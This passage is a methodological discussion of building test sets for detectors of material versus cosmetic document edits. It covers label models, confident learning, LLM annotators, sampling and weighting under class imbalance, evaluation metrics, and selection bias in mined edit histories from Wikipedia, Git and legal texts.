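A label model estimates how accurate each rule is without any gold labels. It relies on the fact that accurate rules tend to agree with each other. Suppose rules A, B and C vote on every edit, and their accuracies are *a*, *b* and *c*. If they make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both classes, A and B agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

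agreement of A and B = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Each pair of rules gives one such equation, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Say A and B agree on 74% of edits, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then

(2*a* − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) ÷ (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64

and *a* is 90%, provided that the rules do better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Ratner and colleagues extend the idea to many rules that may abstain, by searching for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. Their system then gives the more accurate rules more weight and produces a probability for each label.

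The calculation fails when rules share a source of evidence. Suppose B and C both search the developer's message, so that C is wrong whenever B is. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they now agree on 90% of edits. The equations then estimate accuracies of 72% for A, an impossible 105% for B and 87% for C. A, the most accurate rule, now gets the lowest estimate because it is the only one with a separate source of evidence.

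Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten rules. Five always give the same label as each other and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and the other five at 50%.

Their system can search the votes for correlated rules, but it needs a threshold. On one of their tasks, including too many correlations made the labels worse. A builder usually already knows which signals share a source. The "minor edit" flag and the edit summary come from the same Wikipedia editor, and the category letter and the stated consequences come from the same 3GPP proposer. The simplest remedy is to merge such signals into one vote.

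Even a correct label model may add little. In five of Ratner and colleagues' projects, which averaged 1.2 to 2.3 votes per item, weighting the rules improved accuracy over a simple majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points. An edit with only one vote gets the same label either way. Ratner and colleagues also built the system to produce training data and assumed that its users would have a separate, hand-labelled test set. For someone building that test set, a label model is a way to decide which edits to check first.

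### Finding suspect labels with a classifier

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed, looks for labels that a trained classifier finds implausible:

1. Divide the edits into, say, ten parts. Train a classifier on the weak labels of nine parts and apply it to the tenth, repeating until every edit has a probability for each class from a classifier that never saw its label.
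2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the edits that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an edit if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach theirs, the most probable one counts.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 for material edits and 0.90 for cosmetic ones, and the classifier gives an edit labelled cosmetic a probability of 0.45 for "material" and 0.55 for "cosmetic". "Cosmetic" is still the more likely class, but 0.55 is well below its threshold and 0.45 is above the threshold for "material", so the method flags the edit. Separate thresholds are useful here because classifiers often give the rarer class low probabilities.

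Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an edit's true class. This is doubtful, since a change from "shall" to "may" is much easier to mislabel than a new paragraph. If nearly all one-word changes have the weak label "cosmetic", the classifier will learn to label them the same way and won't flag the wrong ones. The method should therefore be better at finding random labeling errors than a rule's systematic ones.

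Some evidence from images suggests that the flags can miss errors that people would notice. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, in a standard collection of small photographs, the errors that confident learning found did not match the ones people recognised. The 2021 study of test sets had people verify the flagged labels, which is the right way to use them. The flags can't replace the random audit, because flagged edits contain far more errors than the rest, so an error rate estimated from them would be too high.

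### Language models as annotators

A language model can label edits without training on the weak labels, so it won't necessarily repeat their mistakes. The 2024 paper *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* combined several models and prompts to look for labelling errors in existing datasets. The more confidently the models disagreed with a label, the more likely it was to be wrong.

Language models are clearly better than keyword rules at labeling the purpose of a commit. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares both with 618 human labels. Keyword rules reached a kappa of 0.38, and three language models reached between 0.69 and 0.71. The models disagreed on about one commit in six, and a majority vote was right on only about half of those, so it makes sense to have a person label them.

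But the three models agreed with each other (0.84) more than any of them agreed with the human labels. Some of that gap must come from mistakes in the human labels, which are noisy by the study's own account. The rest suggests that the models make the same mistakes, as rules with a shared source can. People should therefore also check a random sample of the edits the models agree on.

In other studies, the disagreements between models and people follow a pattern. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) reports kappas of 0.744 and 0.787 on two sets of commit messages, with most disagreements between overlapping categories. Some of these disagreements would disappear with only two classes. *What Were You Thinking?* (2025) found agreement on 156 of 198 judgments about why developers refactored code, but people tended to cite future needs where the models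 cited immediate benefits. A test set builder can avoid that problem by labeling the effect of an edit rather than the reason for it.

The wording of the question can change many labels. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied how US federal regulations changed between the proposed and final versions. They had GPT-5-mini sort the changes into 14 types, one of which was "cosmetic only". They then had the same model relabel the cosmetic changes as either cosmetic or substantive, with instructions to choose "substantive" when in doubt. It kept 3,485 as cosmetic and switched 1,972 (36%) to substantive. The instruction about doubt probably explains some of the switches, but a builder who used only the first prompt would have left all 1,972 in the cosmetic class.

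Spangher and colleagues' human checks provide only limited evidence that the labels are accurate. Across eleven tasks, one annotator who could see the model's answers accepted 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. For the type of change, the annotator accepted all ten labels, but finding no errors in a sample of ten is compatible with an error rate of nearly 30%.

They ran a better check on whether the final rule had borrowed wording from a public comment. They hid the model's label and mixed 51 cases it had called direct borrowing with 19 it had not. The annotator confirmed 80% of the 51, but also found borrowed wording in most of the 19. A check of only the 51 would have missed the second kind of error. (Highlighting the words that the comment and the rule had in common may have nudged the annotator towards seeing borrowing.)

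#### A test for replacing annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and asks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. If ρ(model) is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, the model wins when

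ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human labour. A model that beats at least half of the annotators passes, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model did. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different items, and reports that about 100 items are often enough.

The test is risky for edits because ties count in favour of both the model and the person. Suppose the model and all the people agree on 95 easy edits out of 100, and the model alone is wrong on the other five. Then ρ(model) is 0.95 and ρ(person) is 1. With an ε of 0.1, the model passes even though it got every hard edit wrong. A builder should run the test separately on the hard edits, such as those that change a few words and no numbers.

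#### Testing a relative of the annotator

The worst case is a test set labelled by one model and then used to test a similar one. Suppose a collection has 100 material edits and the labelling model misses 20 of them. A detector built on a closely related model misses the same 20 and flags the other 80, so its measured miss rate is 0, though its true rate is 20%. An unrelated detector flags 90 of the 100, including 18 of the 20 that the labeller missed. Its measured miss rate is 10%, and those 18 correct flags count as false alarms, so it scores worse than the related detector even though it misses half as many material edits.

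High agreement doesn't rule this out if all the labels come from a single model. In the study of EU corrections, two readers agreed on which corrections were serious with a kappa of 0.92, but both readers were Claude, so the kappa shows only that Claude was consistent. The study replaced a planned review by a lawyer with one by ChatGPT and Gemini, which saw Claude's classifications first.

Using a labelling model from a different developer reduces the risk, but the agreement among the three commit classifiers suggests that some would remain. Letting models suggest labels while keeping the reference answers separate is safer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), for example, an AI assistant extracted 186 links between old clauses and their amendments from Indian solar regulations. It had no access to the reference links used for scoring.

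### Rules for human checkers

Annotators should judge an edit before they see the editor's message or any suggested label, to avoid the anchoring that may have affected RegTrack. An audit of the cosmetic class should also include edits labelled material, because annotators who know that every edit is supposed to be cosmetic can guess the expected answer. After recording a first judgment, the annotator can read the message, which may mention an effect the text alone didn't reveal, and judge the edit again. The builder should keep both judgments.

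The annotator also needs the edit's context, and if that doesn't show whether the edit is material, the right answer is "undecided". If the audit of 200 edits found 14 material and 6 undecided, the error rate would be between 7% and 10%, before allowing for sampling error.

At least two people should label each edit separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. The separate labels are worth publishing too, because they show how well one expert does alone. *SemaDiff* (2026) labelled 183 commits by whether they changed a program's behaviour, and its authors then debated the ones they disagreed on. Before the debate, their individual labels matched the final ones in 91.8%, 88.5% and 88.5% of cases. A detector that also matches about 90% of the final labels is therefore doing roughly as well as one of these experts working alone.

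## Sampling and scoring when one class is rare

Careful labeling is expensive, so a builder can usually afford to label only a few hundred or a few thousand edits from a collection that may contain millions. How the builder chooses those edits can affect the scores as much as the labels do, especially when one class is rare.

### Which class is rare?

Material edits are rare in some collections and cosmetic edits in others. The answer can even change within one collection, depending on the denominator. RegTrack's 4,772 entries consist of 3,545 unchanged provisions (74.29%), 677 additions, 266 semantic changes, 203 deletions, 71 rewordings and 10 reference updates. These counts from Yu and colleagues give four values for prevalence, the share of items that are material:

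| Items counted | Material | All | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions present in both versions | 266 | 3,892 | 7% |
| All entries, including additions and deletions | 1,146 | 4,772 | 24% |
| Provisions present in both versions whose text changed | 266 | 347 | 77% |
| All changed entries, including additions and deletions | 1,146 | 1,227 | 93% |

The rows with 1,146 are based on the assumption that every addition and deletion changes the law. Material edits are the minority when a tool reads every provision of a new version, but cosmetic edits are the minority when it reads only the provisions that a comparison program has found to differ.

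Wikipedia has a different mix. In the random sample that Yang and colleagues labelled, 33.1% of revisions were wikification, 12.0% elaboration, 11.8% copy editing and 5.5% fact updates. The four categories provisionally counted as material (elaboration, fact updates, vandalism and vandalism removal) cover at most 22% of revisions. But the percentages for all the categories add up to only 82.6, so at least 17% of revisions have no label that three of the four students agreed on. If many of those changed the meaning, the true share of material revisions is well above 22%.

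### From error rates to precision

In a collection of 1,000 edits with a prevalence of 5%, 50 edits are material and 950 cosmetic. A detector that catches 90% of the material edits and raises a false alarm on 10% of the cosmetic ones will flag 45 + 95 = 140 edits. Only 45 of them, or 32%, are material. That share is the detector's precision, and in general

precision = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

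where *p* is the prevalence, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The same detector has a precision of 90% on a balanced set and 97% at a prevalence of 77%. To reach 90% at a prevalence of 5% while still catching 90% of the material edits, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a common mistake. Researchers keep every example of the rare class, discard most of the common class, and report the precision measured on what remains, which is higher than the precision in real use. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that one can instead measure *d* and *f* on any mix of the two classes and then calculate the precision for the prevalence a user expects.

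The calculation works only if *f* and *p* are measured on the same population. Suppose a detector catches 90% of RegTrack's semantic changes and flags 10% of its rewordings and reference updates, but never flags identical text. Among the provisions present in both versions, it makes about 239 correct flags and 8 false ones, a precision of 97%. Combining the 10% with the prevalence of 7% would give a precision of about 40%, because the formula would then include false alarms on a tenth of the identical provisions as well.

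The opposite error is to measure *f* on selected pairs and assume that it holds for all the others. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) trained language models to recognise Quora questions with the same meaning. The best model had an F1 of 80.2% on a test set chosen to be roughly balanced. But among all possible pairs of questions, only about one in 200,000 was a match. When the models were tested on all these pairs, with the cut-off set to find 20% of the matches, no model's precision exceeded 3.5%.

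A false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000 is enough to cause that result, so much of the drop comes from rarity alone. But the models also made strange mistakes, such as matching a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty. Mussmann and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the training data, which contained few pairs of plainly unrelated questions. A test set with only difficult rewordings has a similar gap, since it can't measure how often a detector flags a corrected comma.

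### Four ways to pick the edits

Random sampling is the simplest method, and its results need no correction. It also shows how common each class is. The drawback is the cost, because at a prevalence of 2%, finding 200 material edits takes about 10,000 reviews. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows. For a 95% margin of error *w*, their result implies

number of labels ≈ 1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (*w*² × *p*)

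To measure a detection rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a builder needs about 280 labels at a prevalence of 50% and 6,900 at 2%. In one of Marchant and Rubinstein's experiments, which matched records from two sources, only about one pair in 1,000 was a match. A random sample of 5,000 pairs would contain about five matches, and they call the resulting precision-recall curves "essentially useless". Random sampling was competitive when the classes were more balanced.

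Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, for instance by document type, size of edit or weak label, and then draws a set number of edits at random from each. Every edit must be assigned to a group, which a program can usually do. The sample no longer has the natural mix of classes, but the builder knows exactly how it differs and can correct for the difference. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the method in a simulation, with 60 texts from each of ten groups formed by a model's score. The variance of the estimated detection rate was almost three times smaller than with random sampling.

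Keyword sampling can find hundreds of likely examples in minutes by searching edit summaries, but it distorts the mix of classes the most. Yang and colleagues' comment search raised clarifications from 0.7% of the random sample to 4.1% of the enlarged corpus. Fact updates were about eight times as common as clarifications before the search and only slightly more common after it. The researchers acknowledge this skew as a limitation. Keyword sampling also skews the examples within each class, because an editor who writes "clarify" has probably made a more typical clarification than one who writes nothing.

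In model-guided sampling, a model scores every edit, and the builder makes edits with certain scores more likely to be selected. Whether this saves labels depends on the model. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, used such scores to estimate how often classifiers make mistakes. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong about 1% of the time, combining the scores with strata made 100 labels give as precise an estimate as about 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, sampling by scores alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. On a third dataset, adding strata reduced the gain.

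*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that the guiding model can be smaller than the model under test. For a detector, a guiding model that misses the same edits is a greater risk than a small one. If both miss changes from "shall" to "may", a builder who favours edits with high scores will rarely select one. Giving every edit a minimum chance of selection means such changes can still be included.

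Model scores can also help divide labels among strata. In theory, each stratum's share of the labels should be proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, a rule called Neyman allocation. This gives many labels to a large stratum that mixes material and cosmetic edits, and few to one that is all cosmetic. Nobody knows the standard deviations before labelling, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro allocate by size alone, while *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to guide the allocation.

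### Weighting the sample

Uneven sampling is easy to correct for if the builder knows each edit's inclusion probability, its chance of entering the sample. Each sampled edit then counts as 1 ÷ (inclusion probability) edits. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 edits, 1,000 have a comment that mentions a fee, a limit or a deadline. The builder draws 200 edits from this group and 200 from the rest, labels them all and runs a detector on them.

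| | Keyword | No keyword | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits in the collection | 1,000 | 9,000 | | |
| Edits sampled | 200 | 200 | | |
| Inclusion probability | 1/5 | 1/45 | | |
| Weight | 5 | 45 | | |
| Material edits | 80 | 2 | 82 of 400 (21%) | 490 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Material edits flagged | 72 | 1 | 73 of 82 (89%) | 405 of 490 (83%) |
| Cosmetic edits flagged | 24 | 4 | 28 of 318 (9%) | 300 of 9,510 (3%) |
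| Precision | | | 73 of 101 (72%) | 405 of 705 (57%) |

For example, the weighted number of material edits is 80 × 5 + 2 × 45 = 490. Without weights, the builder would overestimate both the prevalence, by a factor of four, and the precision.

The weights remove the distortion but leave a lot of uncertainty. The two material edits without a keyword together represent 90 edits. If the detector had flagged both, its weighted detection rate would be 92%, and if it had flagged neither, 73%. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 200 runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so the 9,000 edits without a keyword could contain about 25 to 320 material ones. Labeling more edits from that group would improve the estimate most.

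This correction is possible because the builder counted all the edits that matched a keyword, chose among them at random and also sampled the rest. Keyword searches often skip at least one of these steps. If a builder takes only the first 200 search results, the inclusion probability of the matching edits is unknown. Edits that don't match have a probability of zero, so no weight can make the sample represent them. The same is true of edits missing from the record. Yang and colleagues also had a random sample, but their paper doesn't give the number of comments that matched each search, so readers can't calculate weights for the enlarged corpus. Estimates of natural frequencies should use the original 4,977 revisions.

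### Choosing measures

A builder should always report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, with the number of edits behind each. Neither rate depends on prevalence as long as the edits within each class stay the same. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that a builder can use detection rates to estimate precision on a new dataset, but can't use an old precision to estimate new detection rates.

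Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide complete failure on a rare class. In RegTrack's combined task of matching and classifying provisions, one encoder for EU legal text had 89% accuracy but an F1 of 0 for semantic changes, rewordings and reference updates, because all its correct answers were for unchanged, added or deleted provisions.

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, so it reveals the problem. The same encoder scored only 0.44. Macro-F1 still changes with prevalence, because F1 includes precision. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set but 0.71 at a prevalence of 5%.

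There are also two formulas for macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other first averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.76 for the same detector. Opitz reports that the two can differ by as much as 0.5, and that only 23.8% of 42 overview papers from language-processing competitions gave a formula for their measure. For a single number that doesn't depend on prevalence, the average of the classes' recalls is a better choice. With two classes this is

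(*d* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2

or 90% for this detector at any prevalence.

Users also need the precision at a stated prevalence, because it shows how much of their checking time will go on false alarms. If the detector returns a score, a precision-recall curve shows the precision and detection rate at every cut-off and helps the user choose one. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains how to predict the curve for a different prevalence, assuming the detection rate at each cut-off stays the same. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends plotting the curves for several prevalences in one figure, next to the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which does not change with prevalence.

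None of these measures is reliable if a class has only a few edits. RegTrack contains ten reference updates, and if a detector classified eight of them correctly, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100 correct, the interval would be 71% to 87%, and with 160 out of 200, it would be 74% to 85%. Adding thousands of unchanged provisions wouldn't narrow the interval for reference updates.

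Small classes also make macro-F1 unstable. RegTrack's five test laws seem to contain only four reference updates. A model that missed one of these but was otherwise perfect would lose about 2 points of macro-F1 over the six classes.

### A balanced set and a random set

Yu and colleagues suggest that future work could select balanced subsets of RegTrack for evaluation. A balanced set is good for comparing detectors but can't show how common material edits are, so it is best to publish a random set alongside it.

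The balanced set might contain 200 material and 200 cosmetic edits, drawn from strata to cover the important kinds of each. The material half needs changed numbers, changed duties and new exceptions, and the cosmetic half needs both small corrections and long rewrites. The set is mainly useful for showing which kinds of edit a detector gets wrong. The overall rates are less informative because the builder chose the mix, unless the builder recorded the inclusion probabilities and can weight the edits.

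The random set should keep the natural frequencies of the source. If 5% of edits are material, a set of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, which gives an interval for prevalence of 3.8% to 6.5%. The 950 cosmetic edits would be enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 2 points. The detection rate would be less certain, because 45 correct flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 96%. The weighted edits from the balanced set can help narrow that range.

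The balanced set can reuse the 50 material edits from the random set, which leaves 150 to find. If 40% of the edits in a keyword group are material, as in the invented example, finding them takes about 375 more reviews, for a total of about 1,375. Finding 200 material edits by random sampling alone would take about 4,000 reviews. The intervals assume that the edits are independent, so both sets should draw on many documents.

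Even if the detection rate is exactly 90% and the false-alarm rate exactly 10%, precision could be anywhere from 26% to 38% because the prevalence is uncertain. Wrong labels add further uncertainty. A user with different documents can label a few hundred randomly chosen edits of their own and use the prevalence in that sample in the formula instead.

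## Edits that the mined record leaves out

Weights can correct an uneven sample only if every edit had some chance of entering it, and many edits had none. Writers abandoned them, reviewers rejected them, no archive saved them, or the test set builder's filters removed them. If the missing edits resemble the remaining ones, their loss only makes the test set smaller. But if they are harder or easier for a detector, selection bias makes its scores wrong, and labelling more of the remaining edits won't correct them.

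### Drafts and rejected proposals

Suppose someone rewriting a refund policy mistakenly changes "must" to "may", and a colleague corrects the word before the company publishes the policy. No public archive contains the mistake, although a detector is supposed to find this kind of error in texts that no colleague has read.

Rejected proposals can vanish in a similar way. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git*, Bird, Rigby and colleagues (2009) describe how this happens in projects that use Git, a program for storing versions of code. Developers commonly put a change on a separate branch for review, and if the reviewers reject it, someone may delete the branch, so the commits that remain may be "success selected". Bird and colleagues say they had naively expected to see more of the review process in Git's records, and they do not estimate how much is missing.

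Some sources keep edits that were rejected or reverted. The RFC Editor's database still lists the 13% of errata that reviewers rejected, and Wikipedia's histories normally contain the vandalism as well as the reverts. A test set built only from accepted edits will contain few careless or hostile distortions.

It is hard to tell whether these omissions raise or lower a detector's measured miss rate. Reviewers catch the most blatant distortions, which a detector would probably catch too, so leaving them out makes the miss rate look too high. But published material edits are often deliberate and plainly worded, such as a new fee, and may be easier to detect than an accidentally introduced "may". Scoring a detector separately on rejected errata and reverted edits would give some indication of the overall effect.

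### Rewritten histories

Git also lets developers rewrite the history itself. According to *Continuously Mining Distributed Version Control Systems* (2016), a study of how Linux developers use Git, developers are encouraged to merge, split, delete or reorder their saved changes when this makes their work easier to integrate.

Suppose a developer adds a discount for customers "over 65", then saves a correction to include people who are exactly 65. If she squashes the two commits into one, the record contains neither the mistake nor the edit that fixed it. If she squashes ten unrelated edits, they all survive, but as a single combined edit. Bird, Rigby and colleagues recommend looking in developers' own repositories, which may still have the original commits. In February 2009 they found 481 public copies of the repository for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites.

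Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, measured how often developers rewrite histories that are already public. They used Software Heritage, an archive that revisits code repositories and keeps its earlier copies. For each of 111 million Git repositories, they looked for commits that were in one copy but missing from the next. They found such commits in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%.

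That figure is a lower bound. The method can't detect rewrites that took place before the archive's first visit, and those made on a developer's own computer leave no public trace. The rate was also higher for popular repositories, at 3.3% for those with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and 0.3% for those with at most one. Test-set builders who prefer large, well-known projects may therefore be choosing the most heavily rewritten histories, although the archive may simply visit those projects more often and detect more rewrites.

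About 38% of the alterations were in branches for proposed changes and 11% were in main branches. In roughly 8% of the 8.7 million commits where an alteration began, the message changed but the files stayed the same. Two builders who copied the same repository a year apart could therefore get different weak labels for the same edit.

### Versions that nobody archived

A single download of a Git repository can capture all its surviving history, but a web page offers only its current text. Suppose an archive copies a privacy policy every January and July, roughly as often as Amos and colleagues sampled theirs. If the company extends its data retention from 30 days to 90 in February and returns to 30 in May, the January and July copies are identical and the archive misses both material edits.

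When a document is copied infrequently, the record mostly misses short-lived edits, such as mistakes the company soon corrected and changes it withdrew after complaints. The record also combines some of the remaining edits, which probably makes them harder for a detector to judge.

### Fixes without a link

An archived edit can still be missing from a dataset because no note identifies it. In *Fair and Balanced?*, another study from 2009, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues examined bug fixes in open-source projects. Researchers usually find these fixes by searching commit messages for bug report numbers. A report whose number appears in a commit message is "linked". If developers leave the number out, the fix is in the repository but not in the dataset.

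Bird and colleagues compared the linked bugs with all the bugs that developers had marked as fixed. They measured experience by how many bugs the person who closed the report had closed before.

| Project | Fixed bugs | Linked bugs | Share linked | Median experience, all fixed bugs | Median experience, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% | 227 | 277 |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
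| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% | 179 | 218 |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% | 188 | 457 |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 343 | 31% | 114 | 89 |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% | 149 | 219 |

In the projects the researchers mined themselves, the gaps come from developers leaving out links rather than from a poor search. The researchers read 1,500 messages that their program had marked as unlinked and found only six links it had missed.

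In every project except AspectJ, experienced people had closed more than their share of the linked bugs, though the evidence for Apache was weak. (Similarly, experienced Wikipedia editors leave fewer of their edit summaries blank.) In Apache, Gnome and Eclipse, severe bugs were less likely to be linked than minor ones, although the researchers had expected developers to document serious bugs more carefully. In Apache, 63% of the fixed minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of the "blockers", the most severe class.

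Apache's link rates could distort a score considerably. In a project with 500 minor fixes and 500 blocker fixes, a detector that catches 95% of the minor ones and 75% of the blockers would have a true detection rate of 85%. The linked set would contain 315 minor fixes and 75 blockers, and the detector would score 91% on it. If the two detection rates were swapped, it would score 79%. A builder can't assume which group a detector will catch more often, because severity describes the harm a bug does, not the size or subtlety of the fix.

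A large loss does not always mean a large bias. AspectJ and Eclipse both had links for 31% of their fixed bugs, yet AspectJ showed no measurable bias. Three people had closed 81% of AspectJ's bugs, and each had links for 20% to 30% of the ones they closed. They seem to have left out the bug numbers more or less at random.

#### Does the bias matter?

To see whether such bias affects results, Bird and colleagues used BugCache, a program that predicts which parts of the code are likely to contain bugs. When trained on all the linked bugs in an older Eclipse dataset, it found around 90% of them at every level of severity. When trained only on minor bugs, it did better on minor bugs than on severe ones, and training it only on critical bugs had a corresponding effect. The researchers had to exaggerate the bias because they had no complete set of fixes to compare with, so the experiment shows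 that biased selection can skew results but not how much the bias in real data skews them.

*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, 2010) repeated the comparison on IBM's Jazz project, whose tools required developers to link each change to a report. Of 13,367 fixed reports, 82% had a link. The bias towards experienced developers remained, but the researchers found no significant bias by severity. They concluded that such biases probably come from how people develop software and not from imperfect links.

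The severity result is weaker than it looks because Nguyen and colleagues compared the linked reports with all reports, 82% of which were linked. The two groups were therefore bound to look alike, as the researchers acknowledge. Their percentages imply that about 86% of the reports rated "major" had a link, compared with 81% of those rated "normal". That gap is in the opposite direction to Apache's, and it nearly disappears when one counts only real defects.

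They also read 50 of the unlinked reports to find out why the link was missing. In half of them, another change seemed to have fixed the problem as a side effect, and in 18% the fix was outside the repository, for instance on a wiki. So a missing link doesn't always mean a missing edit. Finding out whether the same holds for OpenOffice, where 92% of the links are missing, would require reading a sample there too.

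Herraiz (2012), in *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction*, reports more optimistic preliminary results from two cases, in which a biased dataset was as good for predicting defects as a random sample of the same size. This is somewhat reassuring for training predictors, since a program can learn a useful pattern from unrepresentative examples, but much less so for building a test set. If 80% of the edits in a test set are easy and only half of those in real use are, the score will be too high however large the set is.

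### Length and similarity filters

Filters are the one loss that builders cause themselves. The length and similarity limits in WiCoPaCo and the single-phrase rule in WikiAtomicEdits make extraction more reliable, but they remove edits like this one, from an invented staff handbook:

> Employees may carry over up to five days of unused leave. They must take these days by the end of March, unless they were ill.

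> Up to five days of unused leave carry over into the following year and expire on 31 March.

Almost all the rewording is harmless, but the rewrite drops the exception for illness. A detector has to find that one change among a dozen harmless ones, which is much harder than noticing an inserted phrase. Without such edits in the test set, the measured miss rate will probably be too low. The measured false-alarm rate will probably be too low too, because the filters also remove long rewrites that preserve the meaning.

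A minimum edit length, like the one in HelloFresh, excludes the shortest edits, so a test set filtered that way can't show whether a detector misses single-word changes.

### Uneven sources

Even a builder who loses no edits during mining can only draw on documents with a usable history. VitaminC's edits come mainly from heavily viewed Wikipedia articles and the pages they link to. Editors probably correct errors there sooner than in obscure articles, and more of them argue over the wording. Large software projects have reviewers and rules for commit messages, which a program written by one person may lack.

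Many of the available collections are in English, and some errors in other languages have no direct English equivalent. In German, *darf nicht* means "must not", while *muss nicht* means "doesn't have to". Swapping these two common verbs changes whether an action is forbidden or optional, and an English test set can't be used to check whether a detector would notice.

Legal collections over-represent places that publish consolidated versions and correction notices, such as Australia and the EU. If a government publishes only the amending acts, builders have to assemble each version of the law by hand, and most will choose another country. A detector's results on Australian compilations may be a poor guide to its performance on laws drafted in a different style.

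### Reweighting by edit type

If the test set has the wrong mix of edit types but contains enough of each, the correction is simple. The builder measures the false-alarm rate for each type and averages the rates using the shares in the target population, meaning the edits the detector will meet in use:

false-alarm rate = sum over types of (share of the type × false-alarm rate for the type)

Suppose a detector flags 2% of short cosmetic edits and 20% of long ones. Short edits make up 90% of the cosmetic edits in the mined set but only half of those in the target population.

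- mined set: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
- target population: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

A user who relied on the mined set would expect about four false alarms per hundred cosmetic edits but get eleven. The shares used here must be shares of cosmetic edits, because the false-alarm rate covers only those edits. Correcting the miss rate uses the same calculation, with shares of material edits. A builder can estimate both sets of shares by labelling a random sample of edits, taken either before the filters are applied or from the user's own documents.

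Reweighting makes the rarer type more influential, along with its sampling error. If the mined set has 1,000 cosmetic edits, 100 of them long, the 95% interval for the 20% runs from 13% to 29%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%. With 500 long edits it would be between 9% and 13%. (Both ranges leave out the smaller uncertainty about short edits.)

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of edit that is missing from the sample. Suppose half the edits in the target population are long, but a filter removed every long edit from the sample. If the builder measures a false-alarm rate of 2% on the remaining edits, the rate in the target population is 1% plus half the unknown rate for long edits, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. The only remedy is to find and label some long edits.

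A category of edits can be present in the mined set but still lack some of the types it should contain. Suppose a similarity filter removed every long edit that was more than a light revision. If half the long edits in the target population are complete rewrites, and the detector flags 40% of those, its rate on long edits is 30% and its overall rate is 16%, not the 11% estimated by weighting for length. The length weights were correct, but similarity also affected which edits survived. As Bird and colleagues note, citing work by Zadrozny, a proper correction requires knowing how the selection worked. Builders can easily find this out for their own filters, but usually can't for drafts that nobody published.

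### What to report

A builder should publish the number of edits lost at each stage, or "unknown" where nobody can count them. Edits that lack notes or fail a filter can still be sampled, and labelling 100 random ones from each group will often show the direction of the bias. The table gives invented figures for a collection of staff handbooks in public Git repositories.

| Stage | Edits entering | Edits leaving | Reason | Likely direction of bias |
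|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Unknown | Unknown | Authors corrected them in private | Too few careless errors; effect on the miss rate unclear |
| Review | 12,000 | 2,000 | Reviewers rejected them | Too few careless or hostile changes; effect on the miss rate unclear |
| Merging | 10,000 | 1,500 | Developers squashed them into other commits | Too few slips and corrections; more tangled edits |
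| Archiving | 8,500 | 500 | Owners deleted the repository before the archive's first visit | Too few edits from abandoned projects; effect unknown |
| Weak labelling | 8,000 | 3,000 | The commit message was blank or vague | Too many edits by experienced editors; effect unknown until someone labels a sample |
| Filtering | 5,000 | 2,000 | More than seven words changed | Miss rate and false-alarm rate both probably too low |
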